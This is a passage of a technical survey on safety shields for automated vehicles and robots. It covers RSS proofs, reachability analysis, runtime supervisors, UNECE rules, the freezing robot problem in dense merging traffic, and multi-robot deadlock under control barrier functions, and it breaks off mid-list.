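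Braking power can also change during a drive. In *Safe and Protected*, Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) point out that RSS assumes fixed limits, although a fault or a protection mechanism in the car may disable the brakes. Their monitor predicts how many seconds, *T*, the brakes will remain available. A car at speed *v* then has to brake at *v*/*T* or harder to stop in time. At 10 m/s, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², stopping takes 2.5 seconds. If the brakes will last only 2 seconds, the car has to brake at 5 m/s². If they will last only 1 second, it would need 10 m/s², which is more than it can manage, so it has to swerve or take other evasive action. Hoffmann and colleagues extend the RSS induction proof to this case and report that the monitor uses less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity.

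### Reachable sets

The second step of the induction has to hold for every *w* in *W*, and *W* usually has infinitely many elements. Reachability analysis covers them all at once by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time.

Suppose a vehicle on the main road is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the sensors locate it to within 0.5 m. After one second it will be between 5.5 and 12 m further on, and after two seconds between 5.75 and 26.5 m, a range of more than 20 m.

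For realistic vehicle models, computers can rarely find the exact set, so they compute a larger one that certainly contains it, called an over-approximation. In the example, a cruder calculation might not account for the vehicle stopping after 1.25 seconds of braking, and so let it roll backwards. The lower limit after two seconds would then be 3.5 m instead of 5.75 m. The larger set is still valid for a safety proof, because if it touches no obstacle, no real motion does either. If it does touch an obstacle, the shield has to treat the danger as real, even though it may exist only in the calculation.

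Pek and Althoff compute such sets for the other road users, while Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) compute one for the controlled machine in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*. Their set covers all available actions at once and records which action leads to which part of it. They use its overlap with an obstacle to determine which actions to forbid, and an optimisation program picks the permitted action closest to the planner's. They prove that no permitted action leads into an unsafe region as long as disturbances stay within their bounds, and suggest taking those bounds from measurements of the real machine.

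This kind of computation covers only a limited period, so a lasting safety guarantee also requires a safe end state, as in Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories.

### Program logic and refinement

RSS proofs replace the computation with reasoning about formulas. In Hasuo's presentation, the proof of the following-distance rule starts with the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for its whole response time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the proof only has to check those two moments.

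This shortcut requires the rear car's comfortable braking to be weaker than the front car's emergency braking. Suppose the rear car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². With no response time, both need 25 m to stop, so the formula sets the required distance at zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds match, so they collide if they start 5 m apart.

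An error like this is easy to miss in a proof on paper, and Hasuo notes that most RSS proofs exist only in that form. A program logic makes every step explicit enough for others to check. Eberhart and colleagues extend a classic logic for computer programs to physical motion. Its basic statement is

*A* : [*P*] α [*Q*] : *G*.

If *P* is true when the program α starts, and *A* remains true while it runs, then α finishes, *Q* is true at the end, and *G* is true throughout. For braking behind another car, *P* is the RSS distance condition, α is the braking response, *Q* means the braking car is at rest, and *G* means there is no collision. *A* contains the assumptions about the car in front.

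The logic also has a construct that runs a program while a condition holds, then switches to a fallback. Eberhart and colleagues use it to derive the safety of a whole Simplex design from separate proofs about its parts. They describe their work as the first formal safety proof for RSS in such an architecture.

In refinement, engineers begin with a very simple model, which might specify only that the car is always in *S*. They then add the planner, the monitor and the backup manoeuvre, and later sensors and delays. At each stage they prove that the more detailed model allows nothing the previous one rules out. For a switching shield, the main step is to prove that the decision logic never releases an action that would take the car out of *S*. Event-B is a modelling framework for refinement proofs, and Hasuo mentions work that uses it to make safety rules tolerate errors in perception.

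### Model checking during the drive

Model checking automatically searches the states of a formal model for one that breaks a rule. Searching all possible traffic situations takes too long, but a shield can restart the search from the car's current situation in every cycle. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes such a shield for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. The planner ranks its possible actions, and the shield checks them in order and allows the first one for which it finds no violation. The rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle (the gap divided by the closing speed) must never fall below 2 seconds.

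FOMAAD reports that in simulations of a single-lane and a three-lane highway, the shield prevented collisions and reduced driving efficiency only slightly. The search stays fast because it looks ahead only to the next cycle.

That short horizon leaves a gap in the induction. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 40 m from a stationary vehicle, so the time to collision is exactly 2 seconds. After 0.1 seconds of full braking at 8 m/s², the car is 38.04 m away at 19.2 m/s, and the time to collision is 1.98 seconds, which breaks the rule. The shield therefore rejects every action, even though it approved the one that led here and the car could stop within 25 m. A lasting guarantee requires a default action and a separate proof that this action is safe.

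The rule would also allow the car to merge if it matches the speed of the traffic, because the gaps in front and behind are then not closing and there is no finite time to collision. RSS with the illustrative parameters forbids the same merge because the vehicle in front might brake a moment later.

### Checking that the answer arrives in time

The induction fails if the shield reaches the right verdict too late. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, argue that most existing designs check whether a trajectory is safe but neglect how much time passes between valid trajectories. Their concept, developed at the Technical University of Munich, adds a time limit. If *t* is the present time and *r* is the time at which the last valid trajectory arrived, the supervisor requires

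*t* − *r* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the longest permitted reaction time. Otherwise it assumes a fault in the planner's computer and issues a negative verdict. Moller and colleagues cite a maximum response time of 100 milliseconds for automated vehicles, compared with 700 to 1,500 for people. At 10 m/s, a car covers 1 m in 100 milliseconds and 15 m in 1.5 seconds.

When a trajectory arrives, the supervisor checks whether the car could physically follow it, using limits on acceleration, path curvature, how quickly the curvature changes, and how fast the car turns. It also calculates penalties for straying from the reference path, departing from a target speed, and accelerating uncomfortably.

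The planner runs on a powerful computer with an ordinary operating system, and the supervisor on a separate processor with a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks on schedule. This processor has one ARM Cortex-R52 core running at 800 MHz. Moller and colleagues compared it with a fast desktop computer, using the same recorded trajectories:

| Time per check | Real-time processor | Desktop computer |
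|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.100 ms | 0.174 ms |
| Longest | 1.202 ms | 1.529 ms |
| Largest deviation from the average | 0.102 ms (9%) | 1.355 ms (779%) |

The safety argument depends on the slowest check, and the desktop computer's slowest check took longer than any on the real-time processor, even though the desktop was six times as fast on average. Three further runs of 10,000 trajectories on the real-time processor also produced few outliers, but a measured maximum does not prove that no check could take longer.

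These times do not include a check for collisions with other road users, which the prototype lacks because its processor is not powerful enough for a full one. The prototype also has no fallback yet, so when the researchers inserted gaps between the recorded trajectories, the supervisor only detected and logged them. Messages between the computers sometimes arrived late, and the table does not include that delay.

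A trajectory that keeps the car stationary would pass all the physical checks. It would have a high cost for missing the target speed, but the costs only rank trajectories and don't rule any out.

### Approving an uncertified planner

The separate processor also helps with approval. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Level D applies to the most serious hazards and requires the most rigorous development and testing. According to Moller and colleagues, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any component failing, assume traceable designs and predictable behaviour, both of which learned planners often lack.

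ASIL decomposition lets engineers avoid this by dividing a safety requirement between independent components, so that not every component has to meet the highest level. If a level D supervisor can stop any trajectory that would cause a collision, the assessor can base the approval on the supervisor and its backup manoeuvre, and the planner may remain uncertified.

But the supervisor has to be independent of the planner, and Moller and colleagues' supervisor is only partly independent. It has its own processor but receives the detected objects and their predicted movements from the main driving software, so it inherits that software's perception errors.

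A requirement to make progress is harder to divide this way. The supervisor can prevent a collision by stopping the car, but it has no comparable way to get the car across a junction, so that task stays with the uncertified planner.

### Objects that the car fails to detect

A shield can allow for imprecise measurements, as Kochdumper and colleagues do by including a bounded measurement error in their calculation. But such a bound doesn't cover a vehicle that is missing from the data. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* that the usual methods for keeping automated vehicles safe, including barrier functions and reachable sets, assume perfect perception.

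Chakraborty and colleagues note that stopping whenever perception fails would be impractical because many failures are harmless. A car can safely overlook a parked vehicle far from its planned path, but it may kill a pedestrian it fails to detect on that path. They trained a neural network, SPARQ, to tell harmless failures from dangerous ones. It receives the perceived scene, the planned trajectory and a warning from a separate monitor about where the car may have missed something. It then rates the plan's safety and, if necessary, suggests another plan.

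SPARQ's training examples were recorded scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset, with vehicles deleted from what the planner could see. SPARQ ran 42 times per second, wrongly flagged 8.1% of safe plans and missed 8.5% of unsafe ones. These error rates come from simulated failures and do not measure how often real cars overlook something.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and the same error rates apply on the road. Of a million plans, SPARQ would correctly flag 915 and wrongly flag about 81,000, so about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. A car that braked at every alarm would make little progress. SPARQ is also a trained network, so using it to protect a shield makes the safety argument depend on another component without a proof.

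### What a proof of progress would need

As with Pek and Althoff's proof, the induction holds even if the car never sets off. Kochdumper and colleagues define the task as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, but their safety theorem covers only avoidance. Hasuo likewise says RSS is mainly about safety and can sacrifice progress.

A proof of progress needs a goal and a measure of the remaining work that cannot keep falling forever without the car reaching that goal. In the crossing game from the discussion of computed shields, for example, the goal is the crossing cell. The measure is a pair of numbers (*d*, *g*), where *d* is the number of cells left to the crossing and *g* is the number of steps until the next visible gap in the traffic. The pair with the smaller *d* is smaller, and *g* breaks ties. The car lowers *d* as it approaches. When it has to wait at the crossing, *d* stays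 the same and *g* falls by one per step. When *g* reaches zero, the car goes.

The proof again assumes that other drivers will always leave another gap, and the car still has to use it. If a gap comes at least every 30 steps and the car takes the first one, the proof also gives a deadline for a car waiting directly in front of the crossing.

The assumption about other drivers is the hardest to combine with the safety proof. For safety, engineers want *W* to be as large as possible, so that the guarantee holds even when others drive badly. But a large *W* includes drivers who close every gap, and then no measure is certain to fall. The goal-aware version of RSS that Eberhart and colleagues use guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place only if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If they don't, the car falls back on the ordinary rule, which prevents collisions but doesn't guarantee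 arrival.

### What the rules require of a stopped car

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They combine a general safety requirement with one about disrupting traffic. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. A competent human normally gets out of an entry lane eventually, so a car that often gets stuck in one might not meet this standard even if it never hits anything.

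GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal from April 2026 to clarify the guidance on paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft, which deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. The proposal would allow a car to use an on-ramp, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if others have to adjust their speed. A merging car may therefore wait for a gap and rely on the vehicle behind to slow down a little. The proposal lists kinds of behaviour but sets no time limit, so it doesn't settle when a wait becomes unreasonable.

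This guidance adds no obligations and was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for a revised version.

A car that can't continue driving seeks what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". Another British proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, covers instructions from people such as police officers, for example to give way or move aside. The automated system must have ways to detect and respond to them, but the manufacturer may also rely on a remote operator or let the officer drive. This would help when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, if someone is there to give the instruction. The working group has left remote assistance in general for later.

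The same rules fall under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such provision. The article quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, while WAM gave a date about a month after the vote. The two dates may refer to different agreements.

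## Freezing caused by worst-case assumptions about other drivers

A shield that allows for more possible behaviour by other drivers can approve fewer paths, and in dense traffic it may approve none. Roboticists first described this as the freezing robot problem, for robots moving among pedestrians. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) traces the problem to a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, whose definition covers needless manoeuvres as well as stopping. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (Zhang, Guang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to cars that meet on roads too narrow for them to pass each other.

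### The freezing argument

For a car with a shield, the argument runs:

1. The shield rejects every path on which the car might meet another road user.
2. The positions that another road user might occupy spread out as the shield looks further ahead.
3. Above some density of traffic, these positions together cover every path forward.
4. The shield always permits the car to stop.
5. Therefore the car stops.

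Because the conclusion follows from the premises, the car can count on moving only if at least one premise is false. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes much of the freezing to the spread of predicted positions, which it calls an "uncertainty explosion".

In the merging scene, predicted positions fill the gap in less than two seconds. Two successive vehicles on the main road travel at 10 m/s, 15 m apart. Suppose the shield allows for the front one braking at 8 m/s² and the rear one accelerating at 3 m/s². For the first 1.25 seconds, until the front vehicle could have stopped, the space certain to stay free after *t* seconds is

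15 − 5.5*t*² metres.

After about 1.35 seconds, less than 5 m of the gap is certain to be free, which is too short for the merging car. After 1.7 seconds, none of it is certain to be free, and a lane change usually takes longer than that. For 5 m to be certain to stay free for three seconds, the gap would have to start at about 42 m. A lane with gaps of that length holds about 21 vehicles per kilometre, while the main road in the example has 50.

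The calculation includes behaviour that drivers have good reason to avoid. If the rear driver accelerated while the front driver braked that hard, their vehicles would crash even if the merging car stayed in its own lane.

### How large a gap the merging car needs

A shield that uses a following-distance rule instead of predicted positions also rejects the merge. As calculated earlier, merging at 10 m/s requires a gap of about 36 m under the illustrative RSS parameters, but the gaps in traffic are only 15 m, or 1.5 seconds at that speed.

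Slower traffic does not solve the problem, because drivers also leave shorter gaps when they drive slowly. The following figures assume that the merging car matches the speed of the traffic and that gaps stay at 1.5 seconds:

| Speed of all vehicles | Distance required on each side | Total gap required | Gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15.7 m | 36.3 m | 15 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.6 m | 18.2 m | 7.5 m |
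| 2 m/s | 2.7 m | 10.3 m | 3 m |

Other parameters would change the distances, but at 2 m/s the available gap is shorter than the car, so no car could merge, with or without a shield, unless another driver made room.

### Making the predictions less pessimistic

A shield doesn't have to predict traffic for the whole manoeuvre if the path ends in a verified stop. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 1.25 seconds, so the prediction has to cover only that time. This shorter prediction keeps the car moving along the entry lane, where main-road drivers have no reason to go. It no longer helps at the line between the lanes, because the car would stop partly in the path of the vehicle behind, as happened with model predictive shielding.

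Traffic rules can also limit the predictions. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier methods that restrict each vehicle's reachable set to what the road network allows. In the merging scene, assuming that the rear driver will not accelerate helps only a little, because the front vehicle may still brake hard. The space certain to be free falls below 5 m after 1.6 seconds instead of 1.35.

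Assuming that the rear driver would respond helps more. If that driver reacts to the front vehicle's braking after one second and brakes equally hard, both vehicles stop with exactly 5 m between them, and the merging car would fit with no margin. Right-of-way rules would have prevented many of the unnecessary interventions in Pek and Althoff's recorded drives, but they don't help here because they give priority to the vehicles on the main road, so no driver has to let the car in.

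Some planners accept a small risk of collision instead of ruling it out. Suppose a planner predicts the rear vehicle's position at the end of the lane change, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 3 m. If the errors are normally distributed, limiting the risk to 1% requires a margin of 7 m, and limiting it to 0.1% requires 9.3 m. The merging car has 5 m behind it, so the planner cannot merge even under the looser limit.

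Yang and colleagues also object that normal distributions describe real driving poorly. For example, if a driver will either let the car in or close the gap, a single normal distribution may be centred on a position that neither choice would produce. Planners can sample predictions instead, but they need a very large number of samples to capture rare, dangerous events.

### Learning each driver's habits

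Yang and colleagues propose a planner that starts with a narrow prediction of how each nearby vehicle will move and widens it when the driver does something unexpected. The prediction is an ellipse of likely accelerations, which initially covers about 0.2 m/s² forwards and backwards and 0.1 m/s² sideways. When the planner observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it enlarges the ellipse to include it. The ellipse never shrinks, so a single hard stop makes the planner more cautious about that vehicle from then on.

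Over the planner's 4-second horizon, a vehicle that accelerates or brakes at up to 0.2 m/s² can end up 1.6 m ahead of or behind the position expected at constant speed. At up to 3 m/s², it can end up 24 m ahead or behind. The merging car has 5 m on either side, so it might fit between two drivers who stay within the 0.2 m/s² limit.

The planner also computes two trajectories. One avoids only the positions that the other vehicles would reach at constant speed. The other, called the contingency trajectory, avoids every position in those vehicles' learned reachable sets. The two must be identical for the first 0.4 seconds, and the planner recomputes them every 0.08 seconds. The car can therefore drive as if the other vehicles will hold their speed, and switch to the contingency trajectory if they don't.

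Yang and colleagues tested this in simulation with traffic from NGSIM, a public dataset of recorded American driving. The car approached at 20 m/s while another vehicle began to change lanes, paused, and then cut in abruptly. They tried 11 initial spacings three times each, which makes 33 runs per planner:

| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Smallest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
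| Constant-speed prediction, same optimiser | 27.3% | 19.9 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Constant-speed prediction, earlier planner | 18.2% | 20.2 m/s | 0.35 m |
| Worst-case reachable sets | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.53 m |
| Learned reachable sets, one trajectory | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 5.61 m |
| Learned reachable sets, two trajectories | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.48 m |

The planner with learned sets but only one trajectory drove more slowly than the worst-case planner, so the second trajectory seems to matter at least as much as the learning, although the one-trajectory planner also used different optimisation software. There were no collisions in 33 runs, but the true collision rate for this scene could be as high as about 9%. The test measured speed, not freezing. When Yang and colleagues increased the sensor noise fivefold, their planner's average speed fell to 16.4 m/s, close to the worst-case planner's.

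They also ran it on one-tenth-scale robot cars. One car tried to overtake at 3 m/s while the other cut in, steadily in one run and erratically in the other, and the overtaking car got past both times. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the experiment did not test the cars' own sensors.

The safety guarantee covers a driver only while that driver's accelerations stay inside the learned ellipse. In the merging scene, a driver who has held a steady speed for a minute may accelerate when a car starts to move in. At 3 m/s², this driver would close the 5 m gap behind the car in 1.8 seconds. The planner would widen the reachable set at once, but by then the car might already be across the line. A record of past driving does not show how a driver will respond to the merging car. Yang and colleagues plan to add models of this interaction.

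### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

Suppose the merging car knew exactly how every vehicle on the main road would move if the car stayed in its own lane. It would predict a steady stream of traffic with 15 m gaps, all too short for its shield to allow a merge. The car would therefore wait, which would make the prediction come true. The prediction leaves out the possibility that the driver behind a gap might slow down if the car started to move over. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* reports the general argument that even perfect predictions of individuals do not prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation.

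Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. Let *r* be the robot's trajectory and *h* the pedestrian's, let *R*(*r*) and *H*(*h*) measure how well each trajectory suits the one who follows it, and let *D*(*r*, *h*) measure how safely they pass. A robot that predicts first and plans afterwards solves two problems in turn:

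choose *h* to maximise *H*(*h*);
then choose *r* to maximise *R*(*r*), subject to *D*(*r*, *h*) ≥ γ,

where γ is the required level of safety. The pedestrian would like to walk straight through the middle, so the robot predicts that there will be no room and makes an unnecessary detour. In reality, the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little. A robot that takes this into account solves a single problem:

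choose *r* and *h* together to maximise *R*(*r*) + *H*(*h*), subject to *D*(*r*, *h*) ≥ γ.

The robot and the pedestrian can now each give way a little, but the robot can still misjudge how far the pedestrian is willing to move. In the example, it used an estimate of that willingness from open space, predicted that the pedestrian would slow down before the door and then dart through, and planned a similarly aggressive move. Sun and colleagues therefore let the estimate of each one's willingness change as the robot and pedestrian approach the door. Their evidence is this one computed example, without trials on people.

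*Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024), a study of simulated pedestrians, also concludes that cooperation can be necessary to get through a dense crowd, and that it can lengthen the paths of the people who make room.

### Experiments among pedestrians

Robots slow down in crowds well before they freeze. Sun and colleagues cite two of Trautman's earlier studies. In one, performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. In the other, the robot did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55 people per square metre.

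The threshold also depends on the robot. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program designed to reduce freezing at up to 1 person per square metre without relying on people to make room. The program predicts where nearby pedestrians will soon be, draws a zone around the positions where the robot could get stuck, and turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids it. Where possible, the robot passes behind people instead of in front of them. In denser crowds, the program leaves the steering to a learned planner.

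To measure freezing, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues simulated one pedestrian who walked towards the robot at 1 m/s and stopped in front of it. They counted a run as frozen if the robot got stuck or swung back and forth for more than 10 seconds. Three earlier methods froze in every run when the pedestrian started 3 m away, and in 81 to 100% of runs when the pedestrian started 4 m away. Their method, Frozone, never froze at either distance. A robot can therefore freeze even when only one person is nearby.

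In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10 to 40% for the other methods. The paper does not report freezing rates for crowds or the number of runs. Frozone depends on having room to turn aside early. A merging car has much less choice, because every route to its goal leads into the same lane.

A robot can also ask people to move. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, trained one that could beep at pedestrians and compared it with a standard learned planner that could not. In their simulation, the people and the robot started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side:

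| People | Time-outs, standard planner | Time-outs, beeping robot | Collisions, standard planner | Collisions, beeping robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 15.8% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 11.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 9.4% |

Beeping almost eliminated time-outs, but with 10 or 15 people the robot collided nearly twice as often as the standard planner. The simulated people were also programmed to move away whenever the robot beeped at them within a certain distance, which real people might not do.

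### Experiments with merging cars

Two simulation studies from 2019 examined cars in traffic much denser than in the running example. In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) placed 60 vehicles, each 4 m long, on a three-lane road with gaps of 0.5 to 3 m. The controlled car had to change lanes within 40 seconds and before its own lane ended, 5 to 40 m ahead. Every 0.2 seconds, each of the other drivers decided at random whether to slow down for a car edging in, with a probability that varied by driver. They always slowed for a vehicle directly in front.

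Saxena and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning, and it learned to edge repeatedly towards the other lane until a space opened. They compared it with planners that optimise a trajectory at every step. The simplest of these computed a 6-second trajectory into the next lane, checked part of it for collisions on the assumption that other vehicles would keep their speed, and braked fully if the check failed. These are the success rates when half of the other vehicles kept stopping and starting:

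| Planner | Cooperative drivers | Mixed drivers | Aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trajectory, first 3 s checked | 23.4% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Optimised trajectory, first 1.5 s checked | 26.0% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
| Optimised trajectory with learned predictions | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 87% | 80% |

The planner with learned predictions had an easier test, because it only had to enter the lane, while the others had to enter it and stay for 5 seconds. It also took longer, about 24 to 29 seconds compared with 16 to 18 for the reinforcement-learning planner.

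The simple planner works much like a shield with braking as its backup. It collided when it checked too little of its trajectory and froze when it checked too much. It froze even though it predicted that other drivers would keep the same speed, which is a milder assumption than the worst case. This supports the argument that ignoring how others react can be enough to make a planner freeze. However, the success rates do not separate freezing from other failures, such as collisions and leaving the road.

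Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, studied the assumptions about other drivers more directly, in a separate project from the left-turn experiment described earlier. Their main road was 150 m long and carried 10 to 14 cars at about 5 m/s, with some gaps below 2 m. Each driver had a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1 and began to make room if

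time for the merging car to reach the merge point < *c* × the driver's own time to reach it.

A driver with *c* = 1 yields to any car that would arrive first, and one with *c* = 0 ignores the merging car until it is in the lane. The researchers ran each planner 1,000 times and counted a run as a time-out if the car had not got through within 50 seconds.

One planner searched through possible futures under a fixed assumption about how cooperative other drivers would be. It was the slowest and had the most time-outs when it assumed that nobody would yield, and it was the fastest when it assumed that everyone would. It collided in well over 1% of runs under either assumption, and also when it assumed *c* = 0.5. Expecting nobody to yield therefore slowed the car without making it safe, possibly because this is still a single prediction, whereas a shield checks a whole set of possible behaviours.

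A planner trained by reinforcement learning directly in dense traffic learned to stand still in the entry lane, so Bouton and colleagues began training in lighter traffic. The resulting planner collided in 2% of runs. That rate fell to about 0.6% when a separate program estimated whether each driver would yield and passed the estimate to the planner.

This program compares each driver's movements with what a yielding and a non-yielding driver would do. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a driver is yielding, and that a yielding driver would now be going 4 m/s and a non-yielding one 5 m/s. If it measures 4 m/s, with a standard error of 1 m/s, the probability rises to 62%. After four such measurements, half a second apart, it reaches 88%. The car gains this information by waiting and watching, but it still has to act before it is certain.

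In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how other drivers make room. The results show that a planner can learn to use cooperation where it exists, but they don't show how often real drivers cooperate.

### When the other driver does not yield

A car that relies on others to make room can cause a crash if they don't. Suppose a merging car enters the main lane at 5 m/s, 5 m in front of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s². If the driver behind reacts immediately, slowing at 0.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, which takes little more than lifting off the accelerator. If the driver reacts after one second, they must brake at 2.5 m/s². A driver who takes longer than 1.4 seconds hits the merging car before starting to brake. Some attentive people are that slow, since human response times range up to about 1.5 seconds.

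The simulated planners show the same weakness. In Saxena and colleagues' test, the planner with learned predictions succeeded 99% of the time among cooperative drivers but only 81% of the time among aggressive ones. Even the best learned planners in Bouton and colleagues' study collided about once in 170 merges, and the researchers say such planners would need an added safety mechanism on the road. Saxena and colleagues likewise suggest an "overseer" that checks each action before the car carries it out.

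Such an overseer would be a shield and could cause freezing again. In the successful runs of the reinforcement-learning planner, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 0.30 to 0.38 m. RSS with the illustrative parameters requires 0.66 m between two cars in the same lane even when both are stopped, so it might have blocked many of these merges.

The merging car can benefit from another driver's courtesy without relying on it for safety. It can drive close to the lane line but stay in its own lane until the other driver has opened a gap and the shield has approved it. In traffic moving at 2 m/s, the other driver has to add 7.3 m to the usual gap, which takes 3.7 seconds of standing still while the vehicle in front moves on. At 10 m/s, the driver has to add 21.3 m, which would take nearly 11 seconds of driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle in front. By then the merging car would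 have used about 107 m of its 150 m lane.

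## Deadlock between vehicles that yield to each other

A merging car may wait for another vehicle to open a gap. If that vehicle is also automated and its shield is just as cautious, it may be waiting for the merging car, and neither will move even though both shields can be correct.

### Two correct shields at a narrow passage

Suppose a road narrows to a single lane for 20 m, as on an old bridge. Two automated cars, each 5 m long, have stopped at the north and south ends, 5 m from the entrance. Each can accelerate at 2 m/s². Both shields enforce the rule that two cars must never be in the passage at once, because neither could get past the other. (Under a rule against collisions alone, both cars could drive in and stop nose to nose in the middle.)

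To clear the passage, a car has to travel 30 m: 5 m to the entrance, 20 m through the passage and 5 m for its own length. From rest, this takes 5.5 seconds, but the other car could reach its own entrance in 2.2 seconds. Each shield accounts for this possibility, so it keeps rejecting its planner's proposal to go.

| | Southern car goes | Southern car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern car goes** | Both are in the passage | Both get through, northern car first |
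| **Northern car waits** | Both get through, southern car first | Standstill |

Both cars get through only if one goes while the other waits. But if they run the same program and each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, they make the same choice. The shields forbid them from going together, so both wait. To get through, they need something that makes them act differently.

The safety proofs of the two shields combine because if each car obeys the rule whatever the other does, the pair obeys it too. Guarantees of progress don't combine this way. Engineers might prove that each car will go once the other has passed or backed away, but both guarantees remain true while neither car moves.

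### The pull of the goal and the push of the shield

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analysed such standstills for robots that can move in any direction on an open floor. Each robot's planner heads straight for its goal and slows down as it gets closer. Each shield uses a control barrier function to keep the robots' centres at least a distance *D* apart. The two shields share the task equally, so at a distance *d* neither robot may approach the other faster than

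γ(*d*² − *D*²)/(4*d*),

where γ is a constant that sets how quickly the safety margin may shrink.

If both robots and both goals lie on one line, and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot, the robots always end in deadlock. Grover and colleagues prove this even when one planner is set to be more aggressive than the other. Both robots follow their planners at first, then one shield intervenes, and later the other. From then on both robots move at the permitted speed, which depends only on the distance between them. If one planner commands a higher speed, its shield reduces that speed by more.

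Suppose *D* is 2 m, γ is 1 per second, and both shields begin to intervene when the robots are 4 m apart and each planner commands 0.75 m/s. Each robot's speed falls below 0.1 m/s after 2.6 seconds and below 0.01 m/s after 5 seconds. Mathematically, the robots never fully stop, so when a monitor reports a standstill depends on its speed threshold.

For any number of robots, a robot *i* that is in deadlock satisfies

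*p*ᵢ + Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) = 0.

Here *p*ᵢ is its planner's command, *x*ᵢ is its position, and the sum runs over the other robots *j*. Each *m*ᵢⱼ is at least zero, and is positive only if robots *i* and *j* are exactly *D* apart. The planner's command acts like a force pulling the robot towards its goal, and each neighbour at distance *D* acts like a spring pushing it back. At least one neighbour must push, or the robot would move. The robots are therefore on the boundary of the safe set, as a single vehicle is at a stall point.

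Two deadlocked robots on an open floor are as easy to free as the single vehicle stuck behind a round obstacle, because a slight sideways push lets them slide around each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* cites an earlier study that found this two-robot deadlock to be unstable.

A deadlock between three robots can be harder to escape. Grover and colleagues prove that three identical robots deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to reach a goal on the opposite side. They stop in a smaller triangle with sides of length *D*, where each robot has two neighbours in directions 60° apart and its shield forbids movement towards either of them. By the balance formula, the shield completely cancels any command that points between the two neighbours, so a small change in the command's direction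 does not free the robot.

The number of possible deadlocks rises steeply with the number of robots. Grover and colleagues count the patterns of robots standing exactly *D* apart, treating each robot as distinct. There is one pattern for two robots, four patterns for three robots and 18 patterns for four robots. For *N* ≥ 3 robots, there are at least ½(*N* + 1)(*N* − 1)! patterns, or about two million for ten robots.

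### Detecting a deadlock and rotating out of it

Engineers can let a deadlock happen and then run a recovery program. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, proposed one with three phases:

1. The robots drive under their shields until the program detects that they have almost stopped short of their goals.
2. The robots circle around their common centre, always exactly *D* apart, until they have swapped sides.
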